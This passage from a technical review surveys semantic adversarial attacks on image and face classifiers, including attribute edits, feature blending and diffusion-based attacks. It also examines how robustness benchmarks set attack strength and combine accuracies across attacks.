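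*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) builds this attack on two existing face editors. The first, a Fader Network, has an encoder that compresses a face into a code and a decoder that redraws the face from the code and the attribute settings. During training, a second network learns to predict the attributes from the code, while the encoder learns to prevent this. The code therefore retains little information about attributes such as glasses, and the decoder has to take them from the settings. The second editor, AttGAN, doesn't require the code to be free of attribute information. It trains the generator to reproduce a face when the attributes stay the same, and uses a classifier to check that an edited face shows the requested attributes.

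The attack uses the same kind of loss as ReColorAdv, and here too the published formula has the two scores the wrong way round. The search adjusts between one and six numbers for a face image with 196,608 colour values.

### A gender classifier and its settings

Joshi and colleagues attacked a small network with standard training that labels faces as male or female in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. They give its clean accuracy as 99.7% in one place and 95.6% in another. They attacked 500 test images and compared their search with a simpler one that tries ten random settings and keeps the most damaging one. The table gives accuracy under attack.

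| Generator | Attributes the attack could change | Gradient search | Worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, one attribute | Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network, three attributes | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| | Eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
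| Three Fader Networks in a row | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN, five attributes | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN, six attributes | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With three attributes in one Fader Network, the attack fooled the classifier on nearly every face. The AttGAN attack looks much weaker, but with five attributes, trying ten random settings lowered accuracy far more than the gradient search did. The 70.4% accuracy under gradient search is therefore a result of the search getting stuck, not evidence of robustness. The attack also allowed Fader settings from −3 to 3 but AttGAN settings only from −1 to 1. CelebA records each attribute only as present or absent, so a setting of 3 is well beyond the training examples, and some of the Fader faces may be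 caricatures.

Joshi and colleagues also analyse a much simpler case to explain why more attributes make a stronger attack. They take a linear classifier with weights ŵ and two classes of points scattered around θ* and −θ* with spread σ. The attacker may move a point only along k fixed directions, the columns of a matrix U, and may change no value by more than ε. If the classifier's margin is large enough to begin with, then

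$$P(\text{error})\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\langle\hat{w},\theta^*\rangle-k\,\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|\hat{w}^{\top}U\|_\infty\,\varepsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first term in the inner bracket is the margin, and the second limits how much of the margin the attacker can remove. That limit grows with the number of directions k and depends on ŵᵀU, which measures how strongly the classifier responds to those directions. If the classifier doesn't respond to them at all, the attack is harmless however far it moves the point. Lp training would help against glasses if it made a network respond less to the direction in which glasses change a picture. The bound doesn't show whether it does, and Joshi and colleagues tested no adversarially trained network.

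Their attack is a fairly pure test of attributes because it adjusts six settings or fewer, which leaves almost no room for noise tailored to the classifier. The generator does add blur and small errors whenever it redraws a face, but these alone did little harm, since the classifier still got 81% to 96% right under random settings for most of the Fader Networks.

A bigger problem is that the edits may make the original labels wrong. Most people would take a face with a moustache for a man's, so a classifier that changes its answer after AttGAN adds one isn't clearly wrong. Other edits may have the same effect less obviously because, as Joshi and colleagues note, generators can't separate attributes perfectly. If glasses were more common on men in the training photographs, a generator could make the whole face slightly more masculine while adding them. Nobody asked people to label the edited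 faces, so it isn't known how many of the errors are real.

### Mixing features instead of attributes

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, gave the attacker many more numbers to adjust. Their generator, StarGAN, can also redraw a face with one attribute changed. The attack takes the generator's inner feature maps for the original face and for the edited one, and blends them:

$$f^*=\beta\odot E(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot E(x,c_{\text{new}}),\qquad x^*=D(f^*)$$

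E is the first half of the generator and D the second, c lists the original attributes, and c_new is the same list with one attribute changed. The symbol ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication, so each entry of the feature maps has its own weight β between 0 and 1. If an entry is 2 for the dark-haired original and 6 for the blonde version, a weight of 0.75 on the original gives 3. Neighbouring entries can have quite different weights, but a smoothness penalty acts on them much as ReColorAdv's does on neighbouring colours.

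Qiu and colleagues' main experiments test face verification, in which a network accepts two photographs as the same person if the features it extracts from them are close enough. The attacker edits one person's photograph until the network accepts it as a chosen other person. They ran the attack on 1,280 CelebA identities against four standard-trained ResNets, editing one of 17 attributes at a time. At the acceptance threshold they used, the networks wrongly accepted one in a thousand unedited pairs of different people.

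| What the attacker could adjust | Impersonations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the plain edit, best of 17 attributes) | 0.08% to 0.31% |
| The strength of the attribute | 0.08% to 0.31% |
| The weight of every feature, average over the attributes | 98.98% to 99.99% |

The attack's success came from the feature weights. Adding blonde hair or glasses alone almost never made the classifier mistake one person for another, and neither did any intermediate shade of blonde.

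Adjusting one or two attribute settings could sharply reduce a gender classifier's accuracy, but adjusting the attribute setting failed to produce impersonations, mostly because the tasks differ. A gender classifier has only one wrong answer, so any change that pushes the image across the boundary is enough. An impersonation has to land near one particular person, and varying a single number moves the image along a line through the space of faces that will rarely pass close to the target. Qiu and colleagues also restricted that number to values between the original attribute and the new one, while the Fader attack could go beyond that range.

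The same freedom makes it hard to know what SemanticAdv tests. With StarGAN's usual layer sizes, the feature maps for a 112 by 112 pixel face would have about 200,000 entries, more than five times as many as the picture has colour values. Searching that many values can probably produce patterns that have little to do with hair or glasses. Qiu and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest version of this worry, that the attack is just an edit plus ordinary noise. They made plain edits, added optimised pixel noise, and tried the resulting pictures on three other networks. These succeeded 3.5% to 14.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% to 23.6% for SemanticAdv. The attack therefore does something that an edit followed by noise doesn't, but this doesn't prove that the rest of its effect is all semantic.

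The success rate depended on the attribute. At a stricter threshold, edits guided by local shapes, such as a slightly open mouth, succeeded less than half the time, while those guided by pale skin or eyeglasses succeeded more often. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the networks handle changes in local shape better than changes in colour. Another possible explanation is that editing the whole face gives the search a larger area to change.

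### Ten people and an L-infinity-trained network

An appendix of the same paper has the only direct result for an Lp-trained face classifier. Qiu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell apart ten people from CelebA, once normally and once with the method of Mądry and colleagues at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Both versions started from the same network, pretrained on a large collection of faces.

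| Training | Clean accuracy | Twenty-step PGD, 8/255 | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | not reported | 0% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 86.7% | 46.7% | 10% |

The L-infinity-trained network retained 54% of its clean accuracy under PGD and 12% under SemanticAdv. Taken at face value, these figures mean that very little of its robustness carried over to SemanticAdv.

The test is tiny, though. The reported accuracies are all whole thirtieths, which fits a test set of 30 photographs, and the paper used only a tenth of its photographs of ten people for testing. If the test set was 30 photographs, the L-infinity-trained network got three faces right under SemanticAdv and the standard one got none. Three out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 2% and 27%, and a difference of three faces could easily be luck. The result suggests that L-infinity training doesn't give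 strong protection, but the test is too small to show whether it gives a little or none.

Qiu and colleagues don't say which network they used to optimise the images. If it was the L-infinity-trained one, this is an ordinary white-box result. If it was the standard one, then images made to fool that network also fooled the robust one nearly every time, and a direct attack could only fool it more often. It is also unclear whether the attack could choose the most damaging of the 17 attributes for each face.

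No one checked whether the edited faces still looked like the same people. A survey measured only how natural the faces looked. Its 77 participants saw an original and an attacked picture for two seconds and chose the more reasonable-looking one. They picked the SemanticAdv picture 39% of the time at the strictest threshold and 45% at the loosest. A rate of 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference.

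### Pictures of objects made from scratch

Outside faces, attacks of this kind mostly do not start from a photograph. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song and co-workers used a generator to produce new pictures of a requested class. According to Joshi and colleagues, the method searches the generator's random inputs for pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and online workers check that each picture belongs to the intended class. Song and co-workers reported that such pictures could fool adversarially trained classifiers, but their datasets were handwritten digits, house numbers and faces, not ImageNet objects.

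In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn and co-workers (2020) tested more directly whether robustness to pixel noise carries over to other changes. They made small adjustments inside a trained generator, where changes to early layers alter coarse features and changes to later layers alter finer ones. They reported that classifiers adversarially trained on pixel noise did worse against coarse changes than classifiers with no adversarial training. This agrees with the results for brightness and for the five changes combined.

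A more recent attack, NatADiff, uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a program that draws a picture from a text prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, steer those steps towards pictures that people would put in one class and a classifier would put in another. At each step, the estimate of the noise to remove is

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_0+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_{\text{true}}+\mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{both}}-s\,b_t\,g$$

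Here ε₀ is the estimate without a prompt, v_true pulls the image towards the true class ("burger"), and v_both pulls it towards a prompt that names both classes ("banana and burger"). The last term uses the gradient g of the classifier under attack to push the image towards the wrong class, with strength s and a factor b_t that depends on how noisy the image still is. With μ = 0.2 and ω and ρ both 7.5, the pull towards the true class has a weight of 6 and the pull towards both classes has a weight of 1.5. The result should be a burger with some features of a banana, so strictly speaking this is a blend of classes rather than an attribute edit.

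### What happened to the adversarially trained networks

In these transfer attacks, Collins and colleagues optimised images on three standard-trained networks and tested them on others, including adversarially trained versions of ResNet and Inception. The images made for ViT-H, a large transformer, give the fairest comparison between the remaining networks because ViT-H resembles none of them. The table converts the published error rates into accuracy. All the attacks shown are untargeted except the last two, which target the class whose name is closest in meaning to that of the true class.

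| Attack, optimised on ViT-H | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet | Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| PGD noise | 94.2% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 89.0% | 92.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 80.0% | 85.2% | 84.6% | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| DiffAttack | 79.5% | 82.8% | 81.1% | 75.0% | 77.6% |
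| ACA | 49.5% | 51.9% | 50.9% | 45.5% | 47.2% |
| Diffusion with classifier gradient only | 64.8% | 64.2% | 64.8% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| NatADiff | 33.2% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 33.0% | 34.2% |

Under NatADiff, the adversarially trained networks were at most two percentage points more accurate than the standard-trained ones. Collins and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gave no meaningful protection, which is fair for these networks. When they optimised the images on ResNet-50 instead, the adversarially trained ResNet scored 34.7% and ResNet-152 scored 27.9%. This gap is somewhat larger, but that may be because the images were optimised on a close relative of ResNet-152.

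It is doubtful that the finding extends to classifiers trained at the usual radii. The adversarially trained ResNet classified 97.0% of the real photographs correctly, the same as the standard ResNet-152, whereas training at an ordinary radius normally lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet much more. The networks in the NatADiff test had probably received only mild adversarial training, in which case they had little robustness to carry over.

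The table also has no row for generated pictures without an attack. Its baseline is real photographs, and classifiers may do worse on any picture Stable Diffusion generates. A smaller test by Collins and colleagues, with 50 pictures per setting, gives some indication of this. The two adversarially trained networks misclassified 28% to 38% of the pictures at the weakest classifier guidance and 60% to 80% at the strongest. The weakest setting still includes some attack, so the true baseline is probably below 28%. Even so, a good part of the errors under NatADiff may come from the generator and the blending of classes rather than from the search for a weakness.

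### Whether NatADiff hides noise in its pictures

The classifier's gradient could add pixel noise to the picture, since a faint pattern is often the easiest way to get the desired output from a standard-trained network. To discourage this, NatADiff averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture, such as rotated and cropped ones, because a faint pattern that works on one copy tends to fail on the others.

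Collins and colleagues also tested the attack without this step. The attacks were targeted and optimised on ResNet-50, but the success rates count any wrong label. Without the step, success on ResNet-50 barely changed, from 96.9% to 98.7%, but it fell from 55.3% to 44.1% on the adversarially trained ResNet and from 58.9% to 46.8% on the adversarially trained Inception. The step left less noise and more visible banana in the pictures, which made them transfer better to both adversarially trained networks. Those networks' errors therefore seem to come mostly from visible content.

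A second experiment supports this. DiffPure adds random noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, which tends to wipe out faint patterns. It cut NatADiff's success rate on ResNet-50, the network under attack, from 99.3% to 71.3%, but on the adversarially trained ResNet only from 65.3% to 61.0%. DiffPure also causes some errors itself. It raised the adversarially trained ResNet's error rate on PGD pictures from 4.9% to 23.3%, so the second drop may understate how much NatADiff relies on faint patterns.

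The labels are better supported for NatADiff than for the face attacks, because Collins and colleagues asked people what the pictures showed. They gave 22 participants 60 pictures each, from 148 classes that are easy to recognise. Participants saw the true class in 91% of cases, the attacker's class in 7% and neither in 2%. Wrong labels on that scale can't explain error rates of about 65%. Labels could be less reliable for the harder ImageNet classes, though, since the attack in the table blends each class with its nearest neighbour, and a cross between two similar dog breeds may have no clear label.

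The setting μ controls this risk. Raising μ from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the adversarially trained ResNet's error rate from 55.3% to 68.0%, but at high values some pictures contained both objects and others showed only the wrong one.

### Separating semantic edits from pixel noise on faces

*STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a study of face verification, is the clearest attempt to separate edits from noise. It compares two attacks that make a network reject a true match. Its own attack, BoundStyle, finds the list of numbers from which the face generator StyleGAN3 can redraw a photograph, and shifts that list by up to a fixed L2 distance. The numbers are unlabelled, but the main directions in which the attack moved them corresponded to changes such as ageing, lighting and head angle. The second attack, DiffPrivate, is earlier work by other researchers and does something similar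 inside a diffusion model.

Shapira and colleagues split each attack's changes into coarse and fine patterns, and found that DiffPrivate's changes extended to patterns about twice as fine as BoundStyle's. Filters that remove fine noise, such as JPEG compression, raised accuracy by at most 6 points on BoundStyle's pictures and by up to 31.5 points on DiffPrivate's. Pixel noise therefore seems to account for part of DiffPrivate's success but very little of BoundStyle's.

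Shapira and colleagues trained a ResNet on BoundStyle faces, with and without additional L-infinity noise of up to 24/255. This comparison is the closest evidence on pixel-noise training, because no network in the study was trained on such noise alone. They also tested DOA, a defence that trains on faces partly covered by an adversarial patch. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that each network still accepted under attack, using 216 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard face collection. The attacks were optimised directly on each network. The first column of results is for people, who judged pairs from both LFW and a second collection, VGG-Face.

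| Attack and limit | People | No defence | DOA | Trained on edits | Trained on edits and L-infinity noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 57.3% | 83.8% | 80.6% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2% | 70.8% | 69.4% | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 33.2% | 39.5% | 35.4% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9% | 71.8% | 85.6% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
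| DiffPrivate, 5 | 54.5% | 41.7% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0% | 33.8% | 42.6% | 38.0% | 47.2% |

Adding L-infinity noise to the training had no measurable effect on accuracy under BoundStyle, which contains no noise. Accuracy changed by about one point in either direction, or two or three pairs. Under the stronger DiffPrivate attacks, which do contain noise, accuracy rose by 7 to 9 points, or 15 to 20 pairs.

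Shapira and colleagues infer that L-infinity robustness doesn't extend to large, coarse edits. Their data support only the narrower claim that it adds nothing for a network already trained on such edits. They didn't test a network trained only on noise, which might still gain something over an undefended one. They treat DOA as a near substitute for that network, and it fits the pattern, with gains under DiffPrivate and small losses under most BoundStyle limits. But DOA trains on patches, which can change a few pixels completely and leave the others alone, so it is rather different from training on noise.

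The column for people comes from a test in which Shapira and colleagues asked 181 participants whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Participants recognised about 85% of same-person pairs when the images were unaltered, but only 33.2% at BoundStyle's largest limit. An edit that hides a person's identity from most viewers has arguably changed the label, so a network that rejects the match isn't obviously making a mistake. At every BoundStyle limit, the undefended ResNet accepted more true matches than people did on both face collections. People may have been stricter, since the network's threshold also accepts 1% of pairs that show different people.

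The undefended network was less accurate than people only under DiffPrivate. On LFW, this happened at the two largest limits, where it scored about 13 points below them. At those limits, the network trained only on edits was still 8 or 9 points below people, while the network trained on both edits and L-infinity noise was within half a point of them.

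## How attack strength is set, and why reported accuracies disagree

Published accuracies for the TRADES model on CIFAR-10 range from 81.3% under one recolouring attack to 1.5% under a composite attack, which applies several kinds of change to the same picture. The model classifies 84% to 85% of unaltered pictures correctly in both studies, so the gap comes from the attacks. When a paper calls one attack stronger than another, the stronger attack may permit larger changes, search them more thoroughly, give the attacker more knowledge or an easier goal, or alter pictures so much that people no longer accept them.

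### Four meanings of strength

It is hard to tell from an attack's name how large a change it permits. Hsiung and colleagues' hue attack can rotate an image's colours all the way round the colour wheel. Kaufmann and colleagues' HSV attack, which runs PGD on hue, saturation and value, has a limit of only 0.02 at the middle of its three strengths on CIFAR-10. A network could do well under one attack and badly under the other without the two results contradicting each other.

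The quality of the search for attack settings can matter just as much. Kaufmann and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 74.1% when they chose the settings by random search, with 1,000 tries per picture, and 7.2% when they used a gradient search.

A weak search also overstates the accuracy of some networks more than others. An L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 scored 38.9% on ImageNet under 50 steps of PGD noise at 4/255, and DINOv2, a large network with no adversarial training, scored 15.3%. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to two of the attacks in AutoAttack, the ResNet-50 fell to 33.8% and DINOv2 to 0.0%. DINOv2 also has the best average in their benchmark, 27.7% over eight attacks, but those attacks use plain PGD too, so a better search might reduce its lead.

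Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's accuracy under attack. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench kept 72.08% accuracy against AutoAttack, but 68.94% against a search that works around a step in the network whose gradients are unhelpful to attacks.

What the attacker knows about the network can change its measured accuracy by tens of points, even when the attack limits stay the same. Kaufmann and colleagues tested an L-infinity-trained Swin-small, with a clean accuracy of 71.1%, under their eight attacks. Its accuracy averaged 58.2% with random attack settings, 50.4% with settings optimised on a standard-trained ResNet-50, and 21.4% with settings optimised on the Swin-small itself. The transfer tests of cAdv and tAdv on a ResNet-152 are also weak, because they do not optimise the attack on the network being tested and they count an attack as successful only if the network predicts one chosen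 wrong label.

Finally, an attack may be strong because it damages the picture. In the user study by Kaufmann and colleagues, people chose the right label for 95.4% of unaltered pictures but only 80.2% of those altered by Glitch, which greys a picture and shifts its colour channels in horizontal bars. They marked another 16% as corrupted or ambiguous. Some of the classifier answers counted as errors under Glitch are therefore not clearly wrong. In the SCOOTER study, people instead judged whether a picture looked edited.

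### Two models with the settings written out

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for TRADES and for two networks trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. In every row, an attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong label. All the attacks had full access to the network except the random search in the last row, which used only predicted labels. The evidence on whether people notice the changes comes from larger ImageNet pictures, because nobody ran these visibility tests on CIFAR-10.

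| Model | Permitted changes | Search | Evidence from people | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | L-infinity noise, 0.031 | PGD, 20 steps | 39% noticed a change at 8/255 | 56.6% |
| | L-infinity noise, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 39% noticed a change | 53.1% |
| | ReColorAdv in RGB, 0.1 | 300 steps | None | 81.3% |
| | ReColorAdv in CIELUV, 0.06 | 100 steps | 42% noticed a change | 64.8% |
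| | ReColorAdv in CIELUV, 0.06 | 300 steps | 42% noticed a change | 59.2% |
| | ReColorAdv in CIELUV and noise | 300 steps | None | 22.0% |
| | Hue, whole wheel | 10 steps | None | 65.7% |
| | Hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation | 10 steps each, random order | None | 16.6% |
| | The same five changes | 10 steps each, optimised order | None | 8.1% |
| | The same five changes and noise | 10 steps each, optimised order | None | 1.5% |
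| Mądry-style ResNet-50 | Hue, whole wheel | 10 steps | None | 70.8% |
| | The same five changes | 10 steps each, random order | None | 31.5% |
| | The same five changes | 10 steps each, optimised order | None | 21.3% |
| | The same five changes and noise | 10 steps each, optimised order | None | 3.7% |
| Mądry's released model | Hue, whole wheel; saturation, full range | Up to 1,000 random trials | Looked edited | 8.4% |

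Some pairs of rows differ in only one setting. Tripling the number of steps lowered TRADES's accuracy under CIELUV recolouring by 5.6 points, and optimising the order of the five changes lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Adding noise to the CIELUV recolouring lowered accuracy by 37.2 points. In these examples, at least, the disagreement is due more to which changes the attack may make than to how it searches for them.

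Other pairs of results don't isolate the effect of a single setting. The RGB and CIELUV versions of ReColorAdv may also permit different amounts of colour change, and the gap between 8.4% and 70.8% reflects both a wider saturation range and a longer search.

### Accuracy curves

Accuracy at a single strength limit can mislead, even when a paper reports the limit fully, because the ranking of two networks may reverse at a slightly larger one. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) therefore measured the accuracy of 16 defended CIFAR-10 models, including L-infinity-trained and L2-trained ones, at 20 strengths for each of nine attacks. The attacks are three kinds of Lp noise, ReColorAdv, two spatial distortions, two attacks on the compressed form of an image, and one attack limited by LPIPS distance.

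Dai and colleagues used a binary search to find the smallest limit at which an attack succeeds on each picture, because running 180 separate attacks on every picture would be slow. If an attack fails at 0.05 and works at 0.1, the next test is near 0.075. Counting the pictures that survive at each limit then gives the whole curve.

A curve of accuracy against attack strength shows where a network starts to fail, but it doesn't put two attacks on the same scale. ReColorAdv runs up to a limit of 0.1 and L2 noise up to 2.5, and there is no basis for treating those limits as equally strong. The noise range extends to five times the usual L2 radius, so an average over the curve includes many strengths that L2-trained networks weren't trained on.

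The ReColorAdv curve also varies two things at once, the limit on colour change and the weight of the smoothness penalty. Dai and colleagues set the weight to 0.0036 divided by the limit, so it falls from 0.36 at a limit of 0.01 to 0.036 at a limit of 0.1. Stronger versions of the attack can therefore move colours further and treat similar colours more differently. The search takes only 20 steps, compared with 300 in the original experiments, so the curve may overstate accuracy.

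Dai and colleagues leave whole-image changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast out of their rankings because they consider them much weaker than ReColorAdv. These changes are much weaker against standard-trained networks, but this is less clear for Lp-trained ones. TRADES accuracy was 65.7% under hue shifts and 69.7% under brightness shifts, compared with 81.3% under ReColorAdv in RGB. Leaving these changes out of a ranking can hide a known weakness of L-infinity training.

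### Calibration against a network trained on the attack

Another way to compare attacks is to measure how accurate a network is against each one after training on it. If that network gets only 15%, then 10% is a respectable score for a network that wasn't trained on the attack.

The original version of Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, uses this idea in a score called UAR, for Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness. For each attack A, they chose six sizes ε and trained networks on the attack at various sizes. The best accuracy that any of these networks achieved at a given size is the adversarial training accuracy, ATA. The score is

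$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the accuracy of the network under test. They picked the six sizes so that the ATA values would be as close as possible to those for L-infinity noise.

The next table shows the published ATA values on ImageNet-100 for Gabor, the attack that covers a picture with small striped patches. The second row is for an invented classifier.

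| Size of the Gabor attack | 6.25 | 12.5 | 25 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 84.0% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 66.2% | 44.7% | 14.6% |
| Invented classifier | 75% | 66% | 52% | 21% | 7% | 1% |

The invented accuracies add up to 222 and the ATA values to 369.1, so the UAR is 100 × 222 / 369.1, or about 60. The UAR is relative to the ATA values, so it is not itself an accuracy. The classifier's average accuracy over the six sizes is 37%.

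UAR gives most of the weight to mild attacks. The largest attack size contributes only 14.6 of the 369.1 in the denominator, so a classifier that matched the ATA at every other size but had zero accuracy at the largest would still score 96.

*MultiRobustBench* computes a separate competitiveness ratio at each attack strength. The ratio is 100 times a model's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack, and the average score is the mean of these ratios. For the six accuracies in the table, with the ATA values as the reference, the average score is about 49 instead of 60. Scoring by the lowest ratio, at the largest size, would give about 7.

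Both methods depend on how well the reference networks learned to resist the attack. If training on an attack is difficult, the reference accuracy is too low and every other network looks better than it should. This is a concern for recolouring, because Laidlaw and Feizi's network trained on ReColorAdv did worse under that attack than their network trained on noise. Calibration also does not measure visibility, since two attacks can be equally hard to learn to resist even if one is nearly invisible and the other ruins the picture.

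A published UAR can be converted to an average accuracy if the ATA values are known. Against the Gabor attack, a standard-trained ResNet-50 had a UAR of 4.9, and one also trained on stylised pictures had 8.1. Multiplying by 369.1 and dividing by 600 gives average accuracies of 3.0% and 5.0%. Reducing the network's preference for texture by training on stylised pictures therefore raised average accuracy by only two percentage points.

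The average UAR over six attacks, called mUAR, rose from 14.0 with standard training to 42.3 with L-infinity training at 4/255. It was 42.2 at 8/255 and fell to 31.8 at 32/255, but in the 2023 revision, average accuracy was still rising at 8/255. The two versions share a name but use different attacks, strengths and numbers of classes, and the attacks in the earlier version target a random wrong label. None of the six attacks behind mUAR is a recolouring, so these trends may not hold for recolouring attacks.

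*MultiRobustBench* includes ReColorAdv, but the paper lists no separate ReColorAdv scores for its Lp-trained models. Those breakdowns are in charts on the project's website. Over all nine attacks, an L2-trained WideResNet-28-10 with a million synthetic training images had the second-best average, 65.44, and its L-infinity-trained counterpart ranked seventh. These ranks can't show which of the two is more robust to recolouring, because ReColorAdv makes up only about a ninth of the average.

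### Matching by perceptual distance

Researchers can also raise each attack's limit until the altered pictures are equally far from the originals in LPIPS distance, then compare error rates. Laidlaw and Feizi plotted error rate against LPIPS distance for noise, ReColorAdv and the two combined, at a range of limits, and found that the combination causes more errors at a given distance.

The method's advantage is that it compares the pictures rather than the attacks' own units. But LPIPS is computed by a neural network, here AlexNet, and an attack can make changes that AlexNet scores too low. In SCOOTER, automatic measures of image quality also predicted people's ratings poorly. An average distance can hide a few badly distorted pictures among many that barely changed.

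Asking people whether they notice an attack avoids relying on a network. In Laidlaw and colleagues' visibility study, participants noticed ReColorAdv at its original limit about as often as L-infinity noise at 8/255, but that result applies to only one pair of limits.

### Composite attacks and the order of changes

An attack that applies several changes in sequence has an extra setting, their order. Suppose a pixel value is 0.5, brightness can shift it by 0.2 either way, and contrast can multiply it by 0.7 to 1.3. The highest value the attack can produce is (0.5 + 0.2) × 1.3 = 0.91 if it changes brightness first, and 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.85 if it changes contrast first. The lowest value is 0.21 with brightness first and 0.15 with contrast first. Each order can therefore produce some images that the other can't.

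The order of the changes also matters when one of them is noise. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues' attack on the Mądry-style ResNet-50 succeeded on 72.3% of pictures when it shifted the hue and then added L-infinity noise, and on 64.6% in the reverse order. If these rates count only pictures that the network first classified correctly, as the paper's other success rates do, they correspond to accuracies of about 17% and 22%. A likely reason is that noise added last can be fitted to the recoloured picture, whereas a later hue shift also alters the noise.

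Five changes have 120 possible orders and six have 720, too many to try on every picture. Hsiung and colleagues instead let the attack learn an order. They give each change j a weight z for each position i in the sequence, with the weights for each position and for each change adding up to 1. At each position, the attack blends the results of all the changes:

$$x^{i}=\sum_j z_{ij}\,A_j(x^{i-1};\delta_j)$$

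A_j applies change j with setting δ_j. The blended image depends smoothly on the weights, so the attack can use the gradient to find weights that increase the loss. It then converts the weights into a definite order and applies the changes in that order in the real attack.

Under the five changes, optimising the order lowered accuracy for every network tested. On ImageNet, the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 fell from 14.0% with a random order to 9.0%, and the standard-trained one from 31.2% to 20.6%. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10 with noise included, the difference between random and optimised orders was statistically significant for every model. If the random version tries only one order on each picture, though, some of the difference may come from the optimised version's extra attempts and not from a better choice of order.

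The order in which the changes are applied doesn't reverse the main comparison. Under the five changes on CIFAR-10, the standard-trained ResNet-50 was 28 points more accurate than the L-infinity-trained one with a random order and 23 points more accurate with an optimised order.

### Why averages and worst cases disagree

Papers that test several attacks often combine the results into one number, and there are several ways to do it. The union accuracy is the share of pictures that withstand every attack separately. If each attack may leave a picture unchanged and every search is perfect, then

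$$\text{composite}\;\le\;\text{union}\;\le\;\text{worst single attack}\;\le\;\text{average}$$

where each term is an accuracy. For TRADES under CIELUV recolouring and noise, the average is 56.4% and the worst single attack leaves 53.6%. The union lies somewhere between 28.4% and 53.6%, and the composite attack leaves 22.0%. A paper could report any of these as the network's robustness to colour and noise.

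Adding more kinds of change to an attack would never raise a network's accuracy if the search were perfect, because the search could leave the added changes unused. With real searches, accuracy sometimes does rise. Laidlaw and Feizi trained one network on recolouring and noise together. Its accuracy was 2.7% under spatial distortion alone but 4.6% under spatial distortion, recolouring and noise combined. The difference is small, but it shows that adding changes can make the search harder.

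An average over several attacks can depend heavily on one of them. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training over L-infinity training partly because their L2-trained ImageNet ResNet-50 averaged 13.9% accuracy over eight attacks, compared with 10.0% for the L-infinity-trained one. That lead comes from the JPEG attack, which alters an image's compressed form and left the L2-trained network with 39.7% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained one with 6.9%. Without JPEG, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% and the L-infinity-trained one 10.4%.

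Ranking these two networks by their accuracy under the worst single attack reverses their order. Both do worst under Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons. The L-infinity-trained network scores 0.7% under this attack and the L2-trained one scores 0.3%. That difference is too small to be useful, and it doesn't measure accuracy under the other seven attacks.

*MultiRobustBench* shows the same conflict on a larger scale. The best average competitiveness ratio was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. The three models with the best worst-case ratios ranked fourth to sixth by average ratio. A model's ratio can't be lower than its accuracy, because the reference accuracy is at most 100%. Every model therefore had an accuracy of at most 3.30% under at least one attack, which is worse than random guessing.

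In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues note that spatial attacks mostly determine the worst-case scores. A model could therefore handle colour much better or worse without changing its worst-case rank. When they added synthetic images to the training data of a perceptually trained ResNet-18, its worst-case score for ReColorAdv fell markedly, but its overall worst-case score hardly changed and its average score rose.

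The later study of continual training by Dai and colleagues has an even clearer example, on CIFAR-100, of a network that is better against recolouring but far worse on a combined score. A network whose last stage of training used only ReColorAdv scored 46.4% under that attack, but its union accuracy over noise, spatial distortion and ReColorAdv was 3.9%. A network trained on whichever of the three attacks did most harm scored 35.2% under ReColorAdv and had a union accuracy of 19.3%. Both networks had trained on recolouring, so the comparison doesn't show whether robustness to noise carries over to recolouring.

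### What a paper needs to report

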